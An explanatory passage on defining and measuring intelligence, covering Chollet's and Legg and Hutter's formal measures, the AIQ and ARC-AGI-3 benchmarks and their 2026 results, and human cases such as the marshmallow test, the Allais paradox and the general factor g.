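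Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition. To use it, the examiner has to choose the tasks and judge how valuable each one is. The formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so its result can't be calculated exactly and depends on the choice of reference machine. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge and seeing which needs the least experience to reach the same level of skill on the same tasks.

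The examiner also has to decide when learning began. If the examiner starts measuring halfway through the quick learner's training, what it has already learned counts as prior knowledge. P might rise to 0.5 and E fall to 0.5, leaving their sum unchanged, but G would also fall, perhaps to 0.3, which would lower the score. The same system would then look less intelligent because it already knew more when measurement began. This problem is especially acute for language models, because their developers train them on a vast amount of text before anyone sets them a task.

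*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive idea. Most people would call a doctor's brilliant diagnosis intelligent, even though it uses skill acquired long ago, whereas Chollet would credit the learning that produced the skill.

Chollet's formula also leaves out computation. A system that needed a data centre to learn each task would score the same as one that learned equally well on a phone. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others could add.

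### Whether resource limits belong in the definition

Some definitions of intelligence, including an early version of Wang's, mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter argued that this addition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every agent has them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might invent a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

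Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as separate from intelligence, much as a car's fuel economy is separate from its speed. In their example, if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They still consider efficiency important, and describe a key goal of AI as getting the most intelligence from each unit of computing.

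The objection that limits are "wrong" works against Wang, since it would be strange to call a computer unintelligent if it solved every problem put to it, just because it had more power than it needed. But the objection doesn't apply to Russell and Subramanian, who allow a machine of any power and ask how well the program uses it.

The charge that limits are "superfluous" is weaker. Every agent has limits, but a score doesn't necessarily reflect how well the agent copes with them. Slow thinking lowers the reward in the example of the 2.8 seconds, but not in Legg and Hutter's own formula, where the environment waits for the agent's move. They could include environments that run a clock, but the framework would then have to include the agent's running time.

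The rat is a good example for brain size, but our intuitions differ for other resources. If one person solves a puzzle in a minute and another takes a week, most of us would call the first quicker-witted. Many would say the same of a student who mastered calculus in ten hours when a classmate took a thousand. Legg and Hutter's score can distinguish the students because it reflects how fast an agent learns from data, which they call being "data efficient". It doesn't distinguish the puzzle solvers unless the slower one loses reward by taking a week.

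So when people ordinarily call something intelligent, they seem to ignore the size of its hardware but take some account of how much time and practice it had. An examiner could reflect this by reporting each agent's reward alongside the time and training it used, and letting readers decide how much differences in time and training matter.

### The giant look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is harder for any definition based on behaviour to handle. As Legg and Hutter recount it, the machine passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in an enormous table of questions and answers. It seems intelligent from the outside, although it contains only stored text.

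Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would need a reply to every possible opening message, and there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters using only the 26 letters and the space. But the machine is logically possible, which is all the objection requires. If it could behave exactly like an intelligent person without being intelligent, intelligence must be something more than behaviour.

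A table that could only carry on conversations wouldn't score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, for the same reason that Deep Blue doesn't. The objection only works for a table that covers a wide range of environments, like Leike's program that memorises AIXI's choices. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could appear to be intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance.

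Chollet reaches the opposite verdict. He argues that someone who writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to every possible query has used intelligence, but the chatbot has no more intelligence than a mathematician's written proof. The formula also gives the chatbot a score of about 0. The table contains the whole solution from the start, so P is about 1, and nothing is left to generalise, so G is about 0. Filling the table from experience instead wouldn't raise the score, because E would be huge and G would still be about 0 if training had covered every question in the test.

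The two verdicts concern different questions. Legg and Hutter are right that the table is as good as anything else that gives the same replies, if we want to know what the machine can do. But the replies are poor evidence of whether the method behind it would work on a problem that nobody had prepared for, because whoever filled in the table had already worked out the replies. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the task itself is all anyone wants.

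Chollet's verdict is awkward, though, because a table that really did cover every situation could handle any problem, yet it would score below a child who was slowly learning to count. Most people also feel that the table isn't intelligent, but they may be relying on experience of real tables, which are small and fail as soon as the questions change.

An examiner who can't look inside a machine can use new experience to test whether it is only looking up answers. A lookup table that covers an hour of conversation has no replies after the hour ends, and any table small enough to build will have gaps long before then. If the examiner writes new problems after the builders have finished, a machine that keeps solving them is almost certainly doing something other than looking up answers.

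## Measuring real programs and people with the definition

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly, but researchers can estimate it by running the agent in a random sample of environments and averaging the rewards.

### The algorithmic intelligence quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test of this kind. They call its score the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ. The test creates each environment by choosing the bits of a program at random until the program ends. A program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs appear more often and the examiner can take a plain average:

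AIQ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here N is the number of programs drawn, and R₁ is the agent's reward in the environment that the first program produces. In the earlier example with three environments, 1,024 draws would produce the guessing game about 256 times, the maze 32 times and the board game once. Adding up the generalist's rewards and dividing by 1,024 gives 0.216, the same as the weighted sum.

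This method counts every program that produces an environment, so the examiner doesn't have to find the shortest one. An older test, the C-test, required that search. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs.

The environments are programs in BF, a language with eight instructions that Urban Müller designed. A BF program moves along a tape of cells, each of which holds a number:

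| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move one cell right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Raise or lower the number in the current cell by one |
| `,` | Read the next input into the current cell |
| `.` | Write the current cell's number to the output |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the instructions between them while the current cell isn't zero |
| `%` | Put a random number in the current cell |

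Legg and Veness added the last instruction so that environments could involve chance. In their main tests, a cell could hold one of five numbers, here called 0 to 4. In each cycle, the test puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on an input tape and runs the program. The program's first output is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and its second is the observation.

For example, the program `,..` reads the agent's latest action and writes it out twice, so action 4 earns 100, action 2 earns 0 and action 0 earns −100. An agent that acts at random averages 0. An agent that tracks the average reward from each action and picks the best one on 90% of its moves averages about 90 once it has learned.

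The first bit of each program determines whether every reward has its sign reversed. In the reversed version of `,..`, an agent that always picks 4 loses 100 a cycle, which cancels its gains in the original. Any agent that ignores its rewards therefore has an expected AIQ of zero. The learner switches to 0 in the reversed version and earns about 90 again. In the Two Coins Game, by contrast, an agent with a fixed habit could beat a learner.

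Many random programs make useless environments. Legg and Veness delete pointless pairs of instructions, such as `+-` and `><`, and discard any program that lacks an instruction to read an action or one to write an output. Because some programs would run forever, Legg and Veness also drop any that take more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The limit excludes some environments that belong in the formula, but raising it had no measurable effect on the scores.

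Legg and Veness found that programs of 20 or more instructions made up a significant share of the sample. If the nine instructions and the end marker are equally likely at each step, each added instruction makes a particular program ten times less likely, but there are nine times as many programs of that length, so the share of programs at each length falls by only a tenth. By 30 instructions, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

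The test also drops the limit on total reward, because an examiner can't tell whether a random program will stay within it. Each episode lasts a fixed number of cycles, and every reward counts equally. Discounting would have given the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

### Getting a precise score

A random sample gives a noisy estimate. If the results vary between programs with a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 10,000 programs has a standard error of 0.5 points, and halving that error takes 40,000 programs. Running the test on several processor cores helps, and Legg and Veness also used three statistical methods:

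- They grouped the programs by length and by the patterns of instructions they contained, and spent more runs on the groups with the most varied results. They then weighted each group by its true share of all programs, so the extra runs didn't bias the score. This made the test about four times as efficient.
- They ran each program with both normal and reversed rewards, so that good and bad luck tended to cancel. For most agents the gain was less than a factor of 1.5.
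- When comparing two agents, they could run both on the same programs, so that neither would win by drawing an easier sample.

They compared six agents. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in this order:

| Rank | Agent | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning to predict from recent history and simulating possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
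| 3 | Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Keeps a table of the future reward to expect from each action after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Tracks the average reward from each action and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random, with an AIQ of zero |

Scores fell in shorter episodes, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently with more simulations per move, but letting it use more of its recent history stopped helping at a depth of about eight.

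Legg and Veness expected this order, which is encouraging but modest evidence, and they describe their result as one data point. They had tuned the learning agents' settings on the test itself, and they used only one reference machine. The results were similar when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation, but these small changes to BF don't show how the agents would rank on a machine that resembled the programming language Lisp, which would favour environments built from lists.

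### A test that can stop at any time

AIQ draws from the same mix of environments for every agent, so many are too hard for a weak agent or too easy for a strong one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed an "anytime" test that adapts to the agent being tested. They wanted it to work for any animal or machine, however able or slow, and to give a usable score whenever the examiner stopped the test.

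A simplified version of such a test starts at complexity level 1, moves up a level after each success and moves down a level after each failure. An examinee who can manage level 6 but not level 7 first fails in the seventh exercise, then alternates between the two levels. An examiner who stops after three exercises knows only that the examinee can manage level 3. After twenty exercises, the examiner has 15 results from levels 6 and 7, whereas a fixed test with one exercise at each of twenty levels would give only two.

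Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give complex environments more influence than Legg and Hutter do, and one version of their test takes the examinee's speed into account. Because each examinee sees only a few environments, the environments must separate good agents from bad ones and react immediately. They must also be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

The test environments are also designed so that no sequence of actions can leave the agent stuck with permanently good or bad rewards. This stops one unlucky move from ruining a short test. But because it rules out irreversible mistakes, an agent gains nothing by being careful to avoid them.

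### Twenty people and a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified form of this test to 20 people and to Q-learning, the same table-based method as Legg and Veness's Q(0). The people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The simplified test didn't adapt to the examinee or measure speed.

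Each person did seven exercises. In each one they moved around a set of connected cells, from three cells in the first exercise to nine in the last. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones, with values between −1 and 1. Both characters appeared as neutral symbols, so people had to find out which was which. The whole test took 350 moves, or roughly 20 minutes.

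| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference in average reward between people and the program wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from people scoring about 0.09 lower than the program to about 0.05 higher. That interval is too wide to show that the two were equal, but it excludes a large human advantage on these tasks.

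Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test wasn't general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. In Carnap's terms, the test failed on similarity, because its ranking was too far from what people mean by "intelligent".

The program had some advantages. The researchers chose its two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, with episodes of 10,000 steps. That is about 4 billion steps if each session was one episode, while each person had 350 moves. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that a longer test would have favoured people. Q-learning needs many steps to learn well, and some people already found the harder patterns very difficult.

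They mostly blame the choice of environments. Weighting by simplicity makes very simple patterns likely, and even the complex environments gave agents little chance to build on earlier knowledge or deal with others. This criticism applies to Legg and Hutter's weights as well as to the test. Legg and Veness reply that the test departed from the formula by using small worlds with random connections, and suspect such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but they gave AIQ only to programs, so their results don't show that it would distinguish people from Q-learning.

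### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Designers of current tests are more likely to build environments by hand. For ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, a studio made 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules, and the player has to work out what counts as winning, whereas Legg and Hutter's agents receive a reward in every cycle.

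The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), follows Chollet, one of the test's designers, in treating intelligence as efficiency. It measures efficiency only by the number of actions. If people complete a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a* actions, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)², with limited extra credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, and in a six-level game the last has six times the weight of the first. The agent must stop if it uses five times as many actions as people need.

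The result isn't the share of games that an agent can finish. Suppose one agent finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as people, and another matches people for four levels and then gets stuck:

| Agent | Levels completed | Actions compared with people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow finisher | 6 of 6 | Twice as many | 25% |
| Quick starter | 4 of 6 | The same | 48% |

The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, so a score of 100% means matching a typical successful player. When the foundation writes that humans can solve every game, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

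The three tests make different choices:

| | AIQ | Test with Good and Evil | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Random programs | Randomly connected cells | Games designed by hand |
| Weights | Shorter programs appear more often | Every exercise counts equally | Games count equally, later levels count more |
| Time | Fixed number of cycles, thinking is free | Fixed number of moves, thinking is free | Fewer actions score higher, thinking is free |
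| Comparison | Random agent scores zero | People take the same test | People playing for the first time |

Program length still plays a small part in ARC-AGI-3. The designers treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together.

### Results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within nine months. In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

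| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model retains between moves. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. This matters more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

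OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Fixing both raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

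As with the student's calculator, the examiner has to decide whether the memory belongs to the agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. This distinction is sensible because a custom harness can contain its designers' solution. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

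Strong results no longer require the largest models. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports scoring 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card.

Some of the early human advantage may have come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, on which people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text versions weren't exact copies, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

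### Checks before accepting a ranking

Two systems should take the same test in the same setup before anyone concludes that one is more intelligent than the other. A widely repeated comparison gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, but only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra's lead was smaller but still large.

The environments should be new to both systems, and the developers shouldn't have picked the best of several attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. When their system scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score. If an agent scores 100 on half its attempts and 0 on the rest, keeping the better of two attempts raises its average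 from 50 to 75.

A small lead may be due to chance. The hidden set used for the leaderboard has 55 games. If scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 4 points for each system's average and about 5.7 for the difference between two independent averages. Claude Fable 5.2's lead of 10.9 points over GPT-6.2 Astra would then be just under two standard errors. Comparing the two systems game by game would measure the lead more precisely, for the same reason that Legg and Veness ran pairs of agents on the same programs.

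It also helps to recalculate the ranking with a slightly different scoring rule. If ARC-AGI-3 didn't square its efficiency ratio, the slow finisher would score 50% and the quick starter 48%, reversing their order. Costs that the score leaves out can matter too. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 and its 62.7% run cost $26,098. The better run was cheaper in this case, but it won't always be when a test counts only actions.

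Finally, a claim about a system's intelligence shouldn't go beyond what the test measures. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately avoids language and specialised knowledge, so a higher score is evidence that a system learns unfamiliar puzzle games more efficiently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called Astra's result impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Before calling one system more intelligent in general, someone should check whether it also scores higher on tests with quite different environments.

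## Applying the definition to individual human beings

An examiner who tests a program knows its reward because someone wrote the rule that produces it, but nobody wrote such a rule for people. An examiner can find out what a person earns and how well they did at school, but not how much either is worth to them, so the examiner has no rewards to add up. The examiner has to infer the reward from the person's behaviour, look for it inside the person, or offer a prize and assume the person wants it.

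### Aims and mistakes in the same behaviour

Economists often treat choices as evidence of preferences. If someone buys tea when coffee costs the same, they presumably prefer tea. This works only if the person chose well. Suppose a player in the Two Coins Game guesses 2 in every round, although the coins are fair and guessing 1 would earn twice as much. Several explanations fit this behaviour equally well:

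| What the player wants | How the player chooses | How well the player does |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Always picks a guess with the lowest expected winnings | As badly as possible |
| To lose money | Always picks the best guess for that purpose | Perfectly |
| To say "two" | Always picks the best guess for that purpose | Perfectly |
| Nothing | Says "two" out of habit | No goal to score |

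The third explanation can be adapted to anyone. If the reward is 1 for whatever a person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, that person's behaviour is optimal. Every behaviour is therefore optimal for some reward, so the claim that a person maximises reward rules out no behaviour until someone specifies the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a more general result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the rule that converts the reward function into behaviour. This rule captures all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Watching for longer can't help, because the observer already knows all the behaviour.

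Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function needs only a few more instructions to generate the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The last two explanations in the table consist of little more than that description, so they are among the simplest. The first two differ only by minus signs on the reward and the planner, so they are about equally simple. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing and always fails to get it or wants the opposite and always succeeds.

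These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a rigged one could give the sensible explanation the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation of a person is longer than the silly ones. The sensible explanation would have to include how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument is plausible, but the problem with the minus signs would remain even if it were wrong.

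People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observation alone, such as that most people would rather win money than lose it. An examiner who assumes this will say that the player misjudged the odds, and will usually be right. But the player's score depends partly on that assumption, and such assumptions vary between people. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Asking people about their own aims doesn't remove the difficulty, because their answers can change with the order of the questions.

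Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by having the examiner choose the reward. The problem remains for anyone who wants to judge people by their own aims, as Sternberg's definition requires.

### Prizes and feelings

Chen divides rewards into external ones, such as money or sweets, and internal ones, such as the release of dopamine in the brain. External rewards are easy to count, but people value them differently. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait for a second one. *Problem solving is embedded in context… so how do we measure it?* points out that researchers who use marshmallows assume the child sees them as a reward.

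The choice of prize can greatly affect how long a child waits. Neuroscience News' *A New Take on the 'Marshmallow Test'* describes a study in which children in Kyoto waited three times longer for food than for gifts, while children in Boulder, Colorado, waited nearly four times longer for gifts than for food. An examiner who used only one of these prizes would underestimate how long one of the groups can wait.

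Internal rewards fit the idea of a person's own goals better, but nobody can measure their total. Chen considers one candidate from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle holds that the brain works to keep surprise low. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of an event's probability. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10 bits. If low surprise were the reward, a person could earn a high reward by sitting in a dark, silent room where nothing happens. Critics call this the dark room problem. One possible answer is that evolution gave people a drive to leave such rooms, but Chen regards this as unsettled.

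Even if a brain scanner could measure people's rewards perfectly, an examiner would still need a common scale to compare them. Suppose the examiner gives each person 0 for the worst life they can imagine and 1 for the best. Someone who wants a quiet garden and gets it scores 1, while someone who wants to cure a disease and gets halfway scores 0.5. The gardener counts as twice as intelligent only because the gardener's goal was easier. Legg and Hutter's agents can't score higher by having easier goals, because they all face the same environments with the same rewards.

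### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the marshmallow test, an adult leaves a child alone with a treat and promises a second one if the child hasn't eaten the first when the adult returns. Chen objects, based on this test, that the definition favours greedy agents. The reply is that a child who waits gets more in total.

That reply assumes that the second treat will arrive. Suppose 15 minutes of temptation is as bad for a child as losing half a marshmallow, and the child thinks the adult will keep the promise with probability *p*. The child gets the first marshmallow either way, so waiting is worth 1 + *p* − 0.5 marshmallows, compared with 1 for eating at once. The child should therefore wait if *p* is 0.9, which makes waiting worth 1.4, but eat at once if *p* is 0.2, which makes it worth only 0.7.

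Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, tested whether children respond to this difference. They recruited 28 children, aged three to five, and gave each an art project before the marshmallow test. An adult offered each child some worn crayons but promised a better set if the child waited, and later did the same with stickers. She kept both promises to half the children, but returned to the others each time with only an apology.

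| | Adult had kept her promises | Adult had broken her promises |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before the first taste | 12 min 2 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Waited the full 15 minutes | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Children of similar ages in earlier studies, who had no such evidence about the adult, waited about six minutes. The sample was small, but the difference was so large that it was unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers found no sign that the disappointed children were just in a worse mood. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Children waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition, compared with 535 and 394 seconds in two groups that had seen an adult break commitments. *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, a 2025 study, reports that five- and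 six-year-olds waited longer when a partner had promised to wait too.

An examiner who counted only the minutes each child waited would have ranked the children in the second group as less intelligent, though they may have been reasoning just as well from different evidence. Counting marshmallows wouldn't have helped, because Kidd and colleagues gave every child three more at the end, whether or not the child had waited. The examiner needs to know the child's expected reward given what the child knew, which is the standard in the course definition of rationality.

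Giving up halfway can also be rational, though it looks like a failure of will because the child could have eaten the marshmallow at the start. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* points out that the longer someone has waited, the longer they may reasonably expect the rest of the wait to be. Suppose the adult will return with a second marshmallow after 2 minutes with probability 0.8 and after an hour otherwise, and each minute of waiting is as bad for the child as losing a tenth of a marshmallow. Waiting two minutes and then giving up is worth 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 marshmallows, compared with 1 for eating at once and 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 for waiting however long it takes.

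Kidd and colleagues don't deny that self-control matters. The test became famous because the psychologist Walter Mischel's team found that children who waited longer did better years later. The children's waiting times correlated with their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for the verbal section. But those figures came from only 35 children, all from a preschool on the Stanford University campus.

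*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used a more varied group of 918 children and concentrated on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree. These children had to wait seven minutes. The correlation between waiting time and achievement at age 15 was 0.24. It fell to 0.08 after adjustment for family background, home environment and early development. Further adjustment for the child's abilities and behaviour at the time of the test reduced it to 0.05, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the difference in later achievement was between children who lasted at least 20 seconds and those who didn't. Waiting time had almost no relation to behaviour problems at 15. By age 26, people from the same long-running project who had waited longer as children had slightly more schooling, but this link also disappeared after adjustment for family background.

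The adjusted figures are the right ones for judging whether teaching a child to wait would raise the child's marks. They are less suited to judging whether waiting is a sign of intelligence, because the last adjustment includes tests of vocabulary, memory and arithmetic, and so removes part of the intelligence in question. Children who waited the full seven minutes scored higher on those tests, averaging about 105 in arithmetic, compared with 96 for the others. They also came from richer families. In a reply reported in Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?*, Armin Falk and co-authors maintain that early differences in patience are important indicators of later success. Whichever view is right, a single test with one treat is a weak measure of a child's ability to plan.

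### Choices that no amount of money explains

Adults depart from the standard model too. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to make two choices between gambles. Each gamble can be described as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
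| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel almost the same and D's prize is much larger. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A matches C and B matches D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Preferring A and D violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions for expressing preferences as expected utility.

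Algebra gives the same result. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of *x*. Preferring A to B requires *x* > 0.10 + 0.89*x*, so *x* must be above 0.909. Preferring D to C requires 0.10 > 0.11*x*, so *x* must be below 0.909, and no value of *x* satisfies both conditions.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) collected many such patterns in *Prospect Theory*. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine having received 1,000 Israeli pounds and to choose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. Of these people, 84% took the certain 500. They asked another group to imagine having received 2,000 and to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between the same final amounts, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

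Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. People also give small probabilities more weight than they would have under expected utility theory. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries for *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020). The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker.

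The implications of these choices for intelligence are less clear. The choices may be mistakes. If so, people should change their answers once someone explains the inconsistency, and some do. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about which answers to Allais's questions were rational, and arguments for one answer persuaded only some of them.

The choices may instead come from limited time and attention. "Avoid losses" is a quick rule that often works, and a person who analysed every gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets would have little time for anything else. Some researchers go further and treat many biases as the best use of limited thought in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly what evolution selects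 for.

Or the examiner may have assumed the wrong reward. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B will know that they gave up a certain million, which may feel much worse than losing with D. If *x* is 0.9 and that regret lowers utility by more than 0.1, preferring A to B and D to C is consistent. It is reasonable to care about regret, but if an examiner can add a feeling to the reward whenever a choice looks wrong, no choice will ever count as a mistake, which is the same problem as with the player who only wanted to say "two".

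The two examples should probably be judged differently. Many people will defend their answers to Allais after seeing the table. Few would defend letting their choice about a gamble depend on whether the same final sums are described as gains or losses, so that pattern looks more like an error by people's own standards. Neither pattern has to reduce expected reward by much. For someone with *x* = 0.9 and no feelings of regret, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.901, so choosing A loses a thousandth of the scale. A person could break the axiom regularly and still get nearly as much expected reward as someone who never does.

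### The general factor

Psychologists mostly measure intelligence without referring to reward. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as vocabulary and rotating shapes. Psychologists summarize this pattern statistically as a general factor, or *g*, which accounts for a substantial share of the differences in test scores, according to IEEE's *Human Intelligence*. Narrower factors, such as verbal ability and processing speed, account for some of the rest.

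In the simplest model, each test score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with *g*. If vocabulary correlates 0.8 with *g*, arithmetic 0.7 and shape rotation 0.6, then vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with rotation, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with rotation. An IQ score estimates a person's position on *g* from a set of such tests.

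The general factor, *g*, and universal intelligence each summarise performance on many tasks in a single number. Legg and Hutter set the weight of each task in advance, based on the length of the shortest program that describes it. Psychologists derive the weights from how scores vary among people, so *g* describes differences within a population. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no *g*, but universal intelligence would still be defined. Psychologists also can't tell from *g* alone what in the brain makes scores on different tasks rise and fall together.

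IQ scores depend on which generation sets the average. In what is called the Flynn effect, average performance has risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, and Chen notes that many scholars doubt intelligence itself has risen that fast. The scores are still useful within a generation. Legg and Hutter describe them as among the most stable psychological measurements and as good predictors of academic performance.

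In some psychological tests, people manage a simulated world, such as a shop that has to reach a certain revenue over time. These tests closely resemble an environment with a reward. Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence tests and tests of complex problem-solving, including simulations of this kind. Skill at earning reward and skill at IQ tests therefore overlap, but each statistically accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

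### Reward gained and ability to gain it

The overlap is weaker outside the laboratory. In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007), Tarmo Strenze combined studies that had tested people's intelligence and followed them into adult life. Test scores had a correlation of a little over 0.5 with education, a little over 0.4 with occupation, and only about 0.2 with income. With a correlation of 0.2, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people would have the higher income about 56% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Strenze also found that parents' social and economic position predicted success nearly as well as intelligence did.

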